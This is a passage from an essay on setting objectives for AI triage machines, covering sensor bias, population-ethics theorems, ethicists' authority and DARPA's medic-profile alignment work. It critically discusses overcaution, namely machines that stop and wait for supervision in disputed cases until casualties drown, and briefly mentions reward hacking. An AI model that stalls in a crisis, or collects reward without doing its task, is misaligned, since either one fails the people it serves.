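A formula can have the right target and fair weights and still fail people whom the machine's sensors read badly. Suppose there are two groups of ten casualties, and in each group treatment would raise the chance of survival by 60 percentage points for five people and by 10 points for the other five. In the first group, a drone's camera can tell who would benefit more. In the second, thick winter coats hide people's breathing, so the machine assigns each person the average benefit of 35 points.

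If medics can treat only five people, a machine that maximises expected survivors picks the five badly hurt people without coats. Nobody in a coat is treated, though half the people in coats would gain just as much. This happens even though every life has the same weight and the estimates for each group are correct on average. The problem can't be detected from the total either, because treating those five adds 3.0 expected survivors, the most that even a perfect camera could achieve. If medics can treat ten, the machine adds five people in coats, chosen almost at random, and the loss does appear in the total, which is 4.75 compared with 6.0 if the machine could see everyone properly.

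If there is time, sending someone to look under the coats would be better than giving people in coats a larger weight. With five places, a weight below about 1.7 changes nothing. Above that, all five places go to people in coats, roughly half of whom gain little, and the expected gain falls from 3.0 to 1.75. Hiding the group from the software would not help either, because the software never had data on who was wearing a coat.

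The liver scheme is a real case of uneven error. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Cancer patients therefore seemed to need a liver less, and they rarely received one through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted separate models to cancer patients and everyone else, and perhaps the cancer patients in the data were healthier in other ways. Nobody could see the problem by reading either model alone, but it appeared when researchers ran simulated patients through both. A rescue service could run a similar test by changing one fact at a time about an imaginary casualty and checking how the rank changes.

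Past treatment can distort a model's predictions in a similar way. Narayanan and colleagues describe a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Trauma records could easily have the same flaw. If ambulance crews have always rushed people with a certain wound to surgery, most of those people will have lived, and software trained on the records might give the wound a low priority.

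### Demands that no ranking can satisfy

Better sensors and longer records would reduce all of these errors. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, raises a difficulty that better data would not remove. People's moral convictions may contradict one another, so that no objective function could satisfy them all. He relies on theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions:

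1. **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. **Inequality aversion.** For any group of well-off people, there is some larger group of badly-off people such that giving everyone in both groups the same level in between would be at least as good.
3. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
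4. **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

All four conditions sound reasonable, but they can't all be satisfied. Suppose people with excellent lives score 100 and people whose lives are barely worth living score 3 or less. Start with the excellent population from the quality condition. Raising everyone in it to 101 and adding a vast crowd at 1 makes things no worse, by dominance addition. Levelling everyone to 2 is at least as good, by inequality aversion, provided the crowd is big enough. Having the same number of people at 3 is better than that, by egalitarian dominance. A vast population at 3 is therefore better than the excellent population, but the quality condition rules this out.

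Eckersley thinks this is a practical problem for software that allocates doctors' time, as well as for autonomous weapons. But the theorem matters much less for triage than he suggests. The casualties already exist, so a rescuer's decisions affect how long people live but not how many people will ever have lived. When the set of people is fixed, dominance addition and the quality condition hardly apply. The other two conditions are easy to satisfy together, for example by adding up everyone's lifetime welfare.

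However, a rescue service can contradict itself about people who already exist. Suppose its staff would rather save ten people from losing both legs than save one life. They would also rather save a hundred people from losing a hand than ten from losing both legs, and would rather save ten thousand from a broken finger than a hundred from losing a hand. But they also think that no number of broken fingers outweighs a life. No consistent ranking fits all four judgements. Most people would probably give up one of the comparisons between injuries, but they may disagree about which, and an engineer writing a formula must drop one of them.

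Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the machine treat two options as incomparable. He proves that this breaks a circle only if at least two of its comparisons are left open, because the others would settle a single open one. Another way is to give each comparison a probability of being right. Any consistent ranking contradicts at least one of the staff's four judgements, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgement must have a chance of 25% or more. In a circle of *n* steps, at least one judgement must have a chance of 1/*n* or more of being wrong.

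A machine that is unsure of its aim still has to choose what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits none is ideal. He also suggests that the machine act on the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. In the flooding building, the robot can save the most expected lives in room A or the most expected years of life in room B. If its owners are 60% confident that lives should decide and 40% confident that years should, A leads by 20 points. If the required margin is 30 points, the robot stops and asks while the water rises, and all four people drown if nobody answers and it does nothing.

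Even when there is time to ask, somebody has to supply the 60% and 30% figures, which may be no easier to justify than an ordinary weight. The probabilities also don't reflect how much is at stake. A lead of 20 points counts the same whether choosing the other room would gain one more year of life or a thousand. To account for the stakes, the designers would need a common scale for lives and years, and they could not agree on one.

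Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not use an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. That is too sweeping for triage, where many choices come out the same on any plausible view. A service could keep a formula and have the machine consult a medic only when the disputed number would change the choice. In the flood, the formula ranks B above A if a further year of life is worth more than 1/160 of a life. If the staff's estimates of that figure range from 1/500 to 1/50, there is reason for the robot to consult a medic. If all their estimates are below 1/160, it should go straight to A.

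### Judgement and exceptions

Some philosophers think no formula could be adequate, even if the people writing it agreed on everything. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this case about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that morality can't be reduced to universal rules that a person with no moral sense could apply correctly in every situation. Deciding well takes judgement, they argue, which a machine that only follows rules lacks. They add that even a machine that always did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons, much as a soldier may obey the laws of war but fight because he enjoys killing.

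The START triage protocol shows how a simple rule accumulates exceptions. It gives a red tag to anyone who cannot follow a simple command, which overstates the injuries of a deaf man with a broken wrist. A rule about hand signals could cover him, but a blind woman who speaks another language would need a further exception, and so would a child too frightened to respond. A sensible rescuer would handle all three cases without a specific rule for each.

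A machine could improve on human triage without capturing all of morality, because human triage already relies on crude rules. In one field exercise, responders' START tags were right only 71% of the time. Machines that learn from examples may also pick up exceptions that nobody wrote down, though they may pick up prejudices in the same way.

But the reply does not show that the rules would work as well without people, who can depart from a protocol and fill in what it leaves vague. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, notes that guidelines for AI often state values so vaguely that developers have to interpret them. A medic interprets a paper protocol at the scene, whereas a software developer has done much of the interpreting months earlier. So the argument from exceptions is strongest against a robot that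 has lost contact with its operators, and weak against one that tags casualties for a medic to check.

The argument about acting for the right reasons has less force in a rescue than in a war, because a soldier's motives may matter to the people he is trying to kill, while people injured in a disaster mostly want treatment.

### Living with misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from a similar doubt and propose something more practical. They write about autonomous robots that go on learning after they leave the factory. The usual plan is to align such robots with human values, and they see four obstacles to it. Somebody has to have the authority to choose the values. A short list of values is vague and a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to encode them with all their background assumptions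 and exceptions. Since no robot will ever be fully aligned, they argue, designers should stop trying to maximise alignment and ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

They compare the problem to building a playground. A builder can't prevent every fall, but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Similarly, they would accept the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution if there are credible limits to the harm, someone can publicly justify the risk and who bears it, and people can revise the judgement later. They would introduce robots in stages. Developers first make the machine's abilities and limits clear, and experts then decide where it may work. Next, the machine learns under supervision in an organisation such as a hospital, and only after that may private individuals use it.

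The staged introduction makes sense for triage. A fire service could let drones locate casualties for a few years before letting them recommend an order of treatment, and record every case where a medic overruled them. Most triage machines have a fixed task and do not set themselves new goals, so their limits should be easier to learn than those of the robots van Lier and colleagues consider.

The playground comparison fits less well, because a council can leave a dangerous playground unbuilt without making children worse off, but people may die under the rubble if a fire service leaves its robots in the garage after an earthquake. Suppose human crews working alone miss 15 of every 100 survivors, and crews with robots miss 8. Refusing the robots because 8 avoidable deaths seem unacceptable would lead to 7 more. The risk of using robots has to be compared with the risk of the rescue that would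 otherwise take place. It also matters who bears the risk, because the 8 might all live in the outlying villages that crews used to reach first.

Revising the judgement may be difficult. The liver scheme had a permanent staff of statisticians, but PSC Support complains that changes the scheme's own advisers had agreed were still not in place more than five years later. A rescue service would need to decide in advance who reviews the records after each disaster and who has the power to change the formula.

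The proposal also leaves the problem of authority largely unsolved. Van Lier and colleagues list deciding who sets the values as an obstacle to alignment, but someone must also decide which risks are acceptable, and a villager and a fire chief may disagree. They would give much of that decision to a group of specialists, including practitioners, regulators, social scientists and ethicists, but they leave open who would oversee the process.

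## The proposal that ethicists and social scientists define the objective

If a formula for triage contains moral choices, perhaps people who study moral choices should write it. The social scientist Heather Roff, who spent years working on autonomous weapons, began to argue along these lines after attending a conference on beneficial AI in 2017. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she complained that AI researchers who spoke of aligning a machine with human values usually meant the preferences of whoever uses the machine. She wrote that scholars in the humanities and social sciences know a great deal about the difference between what people want and what is valuable, and that AI researchers may need their help.

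The complaint fits triage well because it is hard to say who the user of a rescue drone is. The user could be the medic who follows its map or the fire service that bought it. The casualties have the most at stake, but they are not users in any ordinary sense.

Several similar proposals would involve ethicists and social scientists without giving them the final decision. Joichi Ito, speaking at a forum that the National Academies reported on, wanted to "bring the philosophers and the social scientists into the conversation". The Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem* (2018) calls for "input" from philosophers, ethicists and psychologists. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, wants the humanities, social sciences and policy to work alongside engineering. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo comes closer to giving ethicists the final decision. According to the minutes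 in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), she has set out how the UK ministry could have an ethics board with more power to decide than its present panel, which only advises.

The full proposal, that ethicists and social scientists should define the objective themselves, depends on four premises:

1. An objective function contains value choices.
2. Skill in engineering gives nobody special authority over those choices.
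3. Ethicists and social scientists have relevant competence.
4. That competence entitles them to decide, and not merely to advise.

### Values in the reward

The British liver score and the hand-written rewards for delivery drones already support the first premise. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes a more ambitious argument about machines that learn from rewards. Such a machine tries to maximise its total reward, and a hedonistic act utilitarian judges each act by how much pleasure it produces overall. Roff thinks the two have the same logic, with reward in place of pleasure, so engineers who build these machines have adopted, without saying so, a moral theory that they might reject if asked. She adds that some well-known failures of AI are old objections to utilitarianism in a new form. For example, a machine that collects reward without doing its task resembles a person who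 plugs into Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" and enjoys pleasant feelings instead of living a real life.

Roff overstates the match between reward maximisation and utilitarianism. A programmer can reward a robot for obeying the result of a lottery, or deduct a million points if it abandons a patient. The robot would still be maximising its reward, but few utilitarians would regard what it maximises as the good. However, the first premise depends only on her more modest claim that designing a reward is a normative choice, which seems clearly right. When a machine has several objectives, an engineer has to settle conflicts between them, for example by averaging or ranking them, and each method favours some outcomes over others.

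Roff also draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A moderate person knows when to stop, so perhaps a machine could also stop once it has "had enough" reward. This would help with the drone that keeps searching the city centre because its base is there. Suppose the drone earns a point for each of the first 20 people it finds in any one district and nothing for any more. After 20, it can earn more points only by moving to another district, such as the outskirts, even if it would find more people per hour by staying. The idea is easy to code, but someone still has to choose the number 20.

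### What engineers can see

Engineering training doesn't teach how many extra deaths to accept in order to give everyone an equal chance of being saved. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* compares designers to healthcare workers and urges both to recognise the limits of their moral authority. A surgeon may know the odds of an operation far better than the patient but still needs the patient's consent.

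Engineers can reply that only they see the choices that writing the code requires. Suppose an ethics committee tells a team to rank casualties by how much treatment would raise their chance of survival. The sensors are imprecise, so an engineer rounds each figure to the nearest ten percentage points, and ties become common. Many standard sorting routines leave tied items in the order they arrived in, so among tied casualties, the person the drone found first would get help first. This is the first-come, first-served rule that Persad and colleagues reject, and the committee would have adopted it without discussion, because few ethicists would think to ask about a sorting routine.

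The computer scientist Stefano Ermon made a related point in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017). He wanted AI researchers to look for technical solutions where they exist, so that "we don't leave it to non-experts" and the discussion stays grounded in what AI really is. He granted that some trade-offs have no technical solution and that people from different cultures will disagree about them, and he did not claim that engineers should choose the values.

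The engineer who notices the sorting problem should report it, and she might suggest drawing lots among tied casualties. But noticing a choice gives her no better claim to make it. She has a right to refuse to build a formula she thinks wicked, especially since people will hold her partly responsible for the result, but that right doesn't entitle her to choose a different formula for everybody. The engineers' reply therefore doesn't refute the second premise, though it does show that a committee working without engineers would leave many of the values to chance.

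### Whether ethicists judge better

In a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts", Peter Singer defended moral expertise, the idea that training can make someone better at reaching sound moral judgements. Singer argued that moral philosophers are practised at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about moral problems full-time, unlike people with other jobs. He thought it would be surprising if none of this helped them judge moral questions.

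David Archard disagreed in 2011, arguing that philosophers have no moral knowledge that other people lack, because they build their theories out of common-sense morality and test them against it. This is persuasive about easy cases, since most philosophers would drop a theory that implied a rescuer should ignore a trapped child for no reason. It is less persuasive where common sense gives no clear answer. Few people have a settled view about whether a lottery should equalise casualties' chances of being reached or their chances of surviving, and someone who has studied the question can at least explain what each answer would commit them to.

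Researchers have also tested philosophers' judgements directly. Tobia et al. suggest that philosophers' intuitions count as expert only if they differ from other people's and are less easily swayed by factors irrelevant to the truth, such as the order in which someone reads two cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. For example, people who read about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley before they read about diverting the trolley towards him were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

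A second experiment gave philosophers a better chance to use their expertise. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to reflect carefully and consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

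Some of the questions were close to triage. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many would die, so that A meant 600 deaths. Both programmes have 200 expected survivors, so a machine that compared them only on that basis would treat them as tied under either wording. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample showed this effect no less than the other academics. Neither the enforced delay nor familiarity with this type of problem reduced it, and participants who claimed expertise on these issues did no better. Schwitzgebel (2014) reports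 that the effect of the order of the trolley cases seemed, if anything, to grow with expertise.

In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. Overall, framing affected the philosophers slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. In one story, a man on a pier could lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Lay people's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five who would be saved or the one who would be killed, while the philosophers' answers showed no significant effect. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure this difference between the groups was, Wiegmann granted that one might be sceptical, because the study had not corrected for testing several effects at once. But he thought the effect on lay people was real and expected the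 result to replicate.

These experiments are good evidence that philosophers' first reactions are no steadier than anyone else's. They are much weaker evidence against Singer, whose case rested on skill in argument and time to think. Fifteen seconds is little time, and a panel that met for months could read every question in both wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments. A panel would need those skills. The biases were no worse in philosophers than in other academics, so they are no reason to let engineers set the objective instead. A rescue service could sensibly ask ethicists to set out the reasons for and against a weight, but it should not set the weight by quickly polling them.

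### What social scientists can contribute

Social scientists' expertise differs from that of ethicists and is mostly factual. Enrico Quarantelli and other disaster sociologists found long ago that mass panic is rare and that neighbours and survivors do much of the early rescue work. A cluster of people on a collapsed house may therefore be digging for someone, and drone software that reported them as casualties would send medics to the wrong people.

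Social scientists also study who gets overlooked. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg found that many of the more than 700 people who died in the 1995 Chicago heatwave were old people living alone whom nobody had checked on. A drone that searched for movement, shouting or crowds would probably miss people like them.

Training in research methods is useful too. In the Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning*, Roff recalls being "appalled at the lack of rigor" in how the builders of AI systems sourced their data. In an earlier Carnegie Council interview, *Making AI Work, Ethically & Responsibly* (2019), she points out that data accurately reflecting how people treat minorities may still be terrible morally, and that designers may have to skew such data on purpose. If ambulance crews have usually reached wealthy districts first, software trained on their routes would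 also send them there first.

Social scientists can also help with elicitation, which means finding out people's priorities by asking them to choose between cases. To guard against the framing effects seen in experiments, a researcher can describe a choice to half the respondents in terms of lives saved and to the other half in terms of deaths, and distrust any weight that changes with the wording.

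None of this gives social scientists authority over values. Roff herself warns that experiments with moral dilemmas reveal only what people think, which may differ from what they ought to do. A sociologist can show that drones miss old people who live alone, but her methods, like an engineer's, cannot establish how many other casualties a drone should pass over to look for them.

### From knowing better to deciding

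Even if some ethicists judge better than everyone else, it doesn't follow that they should be in charge. The political philosopher David Estlund calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008). A dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to choose his dinner. Authority over people requires a justification beyond being correct. Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that any list of moral experts would meet with reasonable objections.

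The objections would be serious in triage, because choosing the ethicists can amount to choosing the objective. Under the formula that weighs both lives and years, the robot in the flooded building goes to room B instead of room A if a further year of life counts for more than 1/160 of a life saved. Suppose a rescue service asks five ethicists what fraction of a life saved a further year should count for, and adopts the middle answer. They say 0, 1/400, 1/200, 1/100 and 1/50, so the service uses 1/200 and the robot goes to A. If the service had replaced the first ethicist with one who said 1/100, the middle answer would have been 1/100 and the robot would have gone to B. Whoever appoints the panel could predict this result, since ethicists publish their views.

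Legislatures let central bankers set interest rates and regulators approve drugs. They chose these bodies for their expertise, but the bodies' authority comes from the legislatures, which gave them their powers and goals and can take them away. An ethics board could acquire authority over triage in the same way. Its authority would then come from its appointment, so the fourth premise, that competence alone entitles people to decide, would still be false.

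There is a good argument for giving such a board more than an advisory role, since developers can ignore advice. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) criticised the Ministry of Defence for developing AI "at full speed" before it had produced policies for putting its ethical principles into practice. The campaign group blamed the ministry and thought the advisory panel was keen to do its work. Taddeo's board could consider how far a system may fall short of each ethical requirement, depending on how risky its use is. A more modest power would be to stop a triage drone from flying until its developers had answered the board's objections in writing. This would give the board real influence without having it choose the weights.

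### An ethics checklist for a triage drone

The best-documented attempt to build ethicists into a triage project is ATRACT, the British battlefield drone that classifies soldiers' injuries for a medic. The project had a budget of £850,000 and an end date in 2026, according to The Engineer's *Aerial AI project aims to save lives on the battlefield*. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics, led the work on its ethics framework alongside technical colleagues. (The US In the Moment programme has ethics advisers too.)

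Lee, Kenning and colleagues based the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* on the Ministry of Defence's principles for AI and added others from medical ethics, including justice and beneficence. The checklist has eight sections. For each one, the developers mark whether they have dealt with it fully, partly or not at all, and then write a longer account that an auditor can check. Lee told the ministry's panel that the team would complete the checklist at regular intervals.

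Some items on the checklist are firm constraints: the drone must have no lethal mode, medics must be able to override it, and it must not discriminate by race, sex or age. The checklist also sets one explicit priority, that a badly wounded civilian comes before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. An engineer working for an army might not have written that down, so the ethicists probably made a difference.

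But the checklist does not define an objective. It describes military triage as ranking people by "clinical need and survivability", which can conflict. In the example of one ambulance and three casualties, taking the sickest person first lowered the expected number of survivors. Lee and colleagues leave such conflicts to existing medical guidance and to the medic.

That is reasonable for a system that only supports a human's decision. But somebody still has to decide where "mild" injuries end and "severe" ones begin, which affects whom a busy medic looks at first. The checklist requires the team to document this choice but does not specify what it should be. The ban on age discrimination has the same gap. Old people are more likely to die of a given injury, so a model that uses age may predict survival more accurately, but it is unclear whether using age this way is discrimination. Developers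 must define fairness and explain how it applies, so the hardest part of the question is left to them.

In *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, a paper about the project, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight "rather than code alone". Documentation would let a critic find a bad threshold and learn who chose it, but it would not make the threshold right.

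### Acting only where ethicists agree

In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson propose that machines should not make autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. Ethicists would then control how much a machine may do alone, without having to settle their disputes.

The Andersons tested their approach on Nao, a small robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The robot has duties to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's right to refuse it. The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had already judged what was right, and the program derived a principle that fitted them. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to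 prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A physician enters facts about each medicine, such as how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. If the patient still refuses and harm is near, the robot emails a supervisor.

A rule against acting in disputed cases works well when a patient has missed a pill, because the patient can usually wait for someone to read an email. It works badly for people trapped under rubble, who may not be able to wait. Ethicists disagree about which of the two rooms in the flood the robot should choose, so it could wait for an answer until everyone had drowned, as it could under Eckersley's margin. Almost every ethicist would prefer either room to that. The Andersons' rule treats inaction as the safe course even when ethicists who disagree about the best option agree that inaction is the worst.

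The rule's effect also depends on how much agreement it requires. The Andersons speak of what "most ethicists" would accept. If a few dissenters could stop a machine, a few philosophers who agreed with Taurek could prevent it from ever choosing the larger group. If the rule required approval from only a bare majority, the machine could act in nearly every case, and the rule would offer little protection.

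A narrower version of this proposal might suit triage. The machine could act alone where ethicists agree, for example that someone bleeding to death should be treated before someone with a sprained wrist. Where they disagree, it would ask a medic if one could answer in time. Someone with authority would have to decide in advance what the machine should do in disputed cases when there is no working radio, even though the ethicists still disagreed.

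### Whether the objective can be separated from the code

The proposal assumes that one group can define the objective and another can then write the code. This is sometimes possible, as in the DARPA Triage Challenge, where the agency published a table of points and the teams wrote software to earn them. But the table rewarded things that sensors can measure, so whoever wrote it needed to know roughly what the sensors could do.

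An ethicist's definition would rarely be so precise. In the 2019 interview, Roff explains that a military system cannot recognise a combatant, because being a combatant is not something a camera can see. It can recognise a tank or a person carrying a certain type of weapon, and the designer decides that this is "what right looks like". A triage machine has the same difficulty with "the people most in need". An engineer might use stillness as a proxy for need, but this would pick out some people who are dead as well as those who are unconscious, and it would miss a woman walking about with internal bleeding. Tests could measure how often each mistake happens, but someone would still have to decide how many wasted visits to the dead are worth finding one bleeding woman in time. That decision is part of the objective, and nobody could have raised it until the engineer had proposed the proxy.

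The two jobs therefore have to be done together. Ethicists could begin with a rough aim, engineers could list the choices it leaves open, and both groups could watch the software rank casualties in simulated disasters. A panel that read only the phrase "life-years gained" might have approved the liver score. If its members had seen it rank a 60-year-old above a 30-year-old who stood to gain twice as many years, they would probably have asked why, and a statistician could have told them about the five-year limit.

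In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Wallach recommends that universities train scholars in AI, social science and ethics together, because experts in any one field cannot deal with the problems alone. People with that training could convey ideas between philosophers and programmers more accurately, but they would have no more right than either group to decide whose survival counts for more. They would also have to stay with the project after the first version was finished. For example, if a fire service replaced its drones' cameras with radar that detects breathing, stillness would no longer be the best available proxy, and the team would have to decide again which mistakes matter most.

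## Machines set to decide as trusted medics would

Medics have a more practical claim than ethicists to set a machine's priorities because they already make triage decisions. Few medics could write those priorities down as a formula, but engineers could record how a medic decides and build a machine that decides the same way. DARPA's In the Moment programme is trying to do this. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) reasoned that decisions in combat, triage and disaster relief often have no single right answer, so two experienced leaders facing the same scenario may decide differently.

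In the flooded building, one medic might send the robot to the person in room A and another might send it to the three people in room B. The programme tries to give each medic a machine that would make the same choice she would, without trying to work out which medic is right. It then tests whether she would let the machine decide for her.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the roles in its In the Moment programme. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the machines, and CACI runs the trials. The University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses provide advisers on ethics, law and policy. Matt Turek, who managed the programme at the time, wanted a numerical score for how closely a machine matches a person. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), he defines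 trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the machine.

### How researchers turn a medic into a profile

Researchers describe each medic by a set of decision-maker attributes, which are measured tendencies in how a person makes hard triage choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

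| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Puts patients who were not to blame for the situation ahead of those who were |
| Affiliation focus | Puts patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit first |
| Personal safety | Protects herself first when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for more casualties |

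Merit focus is the principle of desert, treated as a personality trait. Earlier trials treated other values the same way. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured how strongly people prefer to save the most lives. Someone with a high score would treat several moderately injured people before one severely injured person, and someone with a low score would treat the severely injured person first, even if fewer people survived. Cohn and colleagues regard such attributes as stable traits. But a medic may favour the larger group because an argument convinced her, and if a better argument changed her mind, her profile would be out of date.

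The measurement has four steps:

1. The medic answers a series of probes, which are short scenarios that force a hard choice. In one, she sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action.
2. Researchers place each answer on the attribute's scale and smooth the answers into a curve, which shows how often she leans each way and how much she varies.
3. The machine answers probes too, and its answers produce a second curve.
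4. A formula called the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two curves are.

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap. For example, if a medic saves the larger group in 80% of cases and a machine does so in 50%, the divergence is about 0.07. Cohn and colleagues first tried a single number as the target, but the scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 even for machines they had designed to match perfectly. Using curves instead separated good matches from bad ones more clearly. However, comparing overall patterns can hide disagreements. A medic and a machine that each save the larger group in eight cases out of ten have the same pattern, but they could still disagree in four of the ten.

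A good profile also takes many questions. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 per person per scenario. One of their trials used about 12 questions for each attribute, and the next cut each scenario to six. They later tried to make up for the shortage by comparing each person's answers with those of a reference group that had answered more questions.

### Steering a language model towards the profile

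The simplest way to make a language model act on a profile is to describe the profile in its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents Kitware's software for doing this. For a high merit focus, the instructions tell the model to favour patients who have shown "moral merit", such as people hurt while helping others. They also let it withhold resources from people injured through crime or their own neglect. The untuned model gets no target and is told only to reason step by step from established medical knowledge.

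In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. The untuned model treated the thief first because of his injuries. With the merit instructions, the same model treated the other person first and gave moral merit as its reason.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested several models on triage scenarios covering six attributes: merit, fairness, following protocol, avoiding risk, continuing care of current patients, and saving the most people. A model was correct when it picked the option closest to the target:

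| Language model | Correct without a target | Correct with a target |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 74.1% |

A model without a target scores about 50% almost automatically, because the test asks for both high and low scores on each attribute and the model gives the same answer either way. With a target, the better models still picked the wrong option in one case out of four. A separate model that other researchers had trained to judge values reached 83%. Newer language models would probably follow the instructions more reliably, but Ravichandran and colleagues point out that they did not link any of these results to a clinical outcome, so even a score of 100% would not show that more patients lived.

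Kitware also developed a method in which the language model scores the options but does not choose between them. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the model rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each option expresses each attribute. Ordinary arithmetic then selects the option closest to the target. They tested the method on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes its use for triage in the programme's first phase.

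Suppose a driver from the medic's own unit has run into a pedestrian, and both are hurt. Treating the pedestrian scores 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, and treating the driver scores 0.1 and 0.9. If the medic's own profile is 0.7 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, the pedestrian is 0.2 away from it and the driver is 1.0 away, so the machine picks the pedestrian. If the medic's profile is instead 0.4 and 0.6, the distances are 0.71 and 0.42, and the machine picks the driver. An auditor could check every number in this calculation, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only an answer. But none of these numbers reflects the severity of the injuries, which affects the choice only if the developers include an attribute for it.

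A second team in the programme built a machine that looks up similar past cases and adapts the decisions made in them, as Molineaux, Weber and colleagues describe in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, whose work DARPA also funded, have the language model construct something closer to an objective function:

1. The model lists the possible actions and the relevant facts about each, such as how badly a patient is hurt.
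2. It gives each fact a weight that suits the target, and the software drops any fact whose weight is below 0.3.
3. The weighted facts add up to a score for each action.
4. The model picks the action with the highest score and explains why.

On 200 triage scenarios, GPT-4o chose correctly 79% of the time with DecisionFlow and 69% of the time with the best simpler method, a majority vote among three answers. With DecisionFlow, the model matched 90.5% of the high targets but only 68% of the low ones. A low target can mean breaking protocol or favouring friends, so some answers counted as wrong may have been better for the patients.

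DecisionFlow has the language model, rather than a medic, choose the weight of each factor. An engineer set the software to drop any factor weighted below 0.3. Suppose a civilian's injuries rate 0.8 and a soldier's rate 0.7, and severity has a weight of 1. If the model gives the soldier's membership of the medic's unit a weight of 0.25, the software drops it and the civilian goes first. If the model gives it 0.35, it counts in full and the soldier goes first with a score of 1.05. When three people checked a sample of the model's work, they found the weighting and filtering step the least accurate. The model also made plain mistakes, such as scoring two strategies for a motorway pile-up at 1.26 and 1.17 and then recommending the lower-scoring one.

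### Whether medics trust a machine that decides as they do

In the first trial to test the programme's central idea, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics the decisions of several machines. A closer match did not significantly predict trust. In the next trial, a closer match significantly predicted trust for the attribute about saving lives but not for the one about quality of life. After the researchers recalculated the match with their reference group, it predicted trust for both. Changing a measure after seeing the results makes it easier to find a pattern by chance, so the recalculation is weak evidence by itself.

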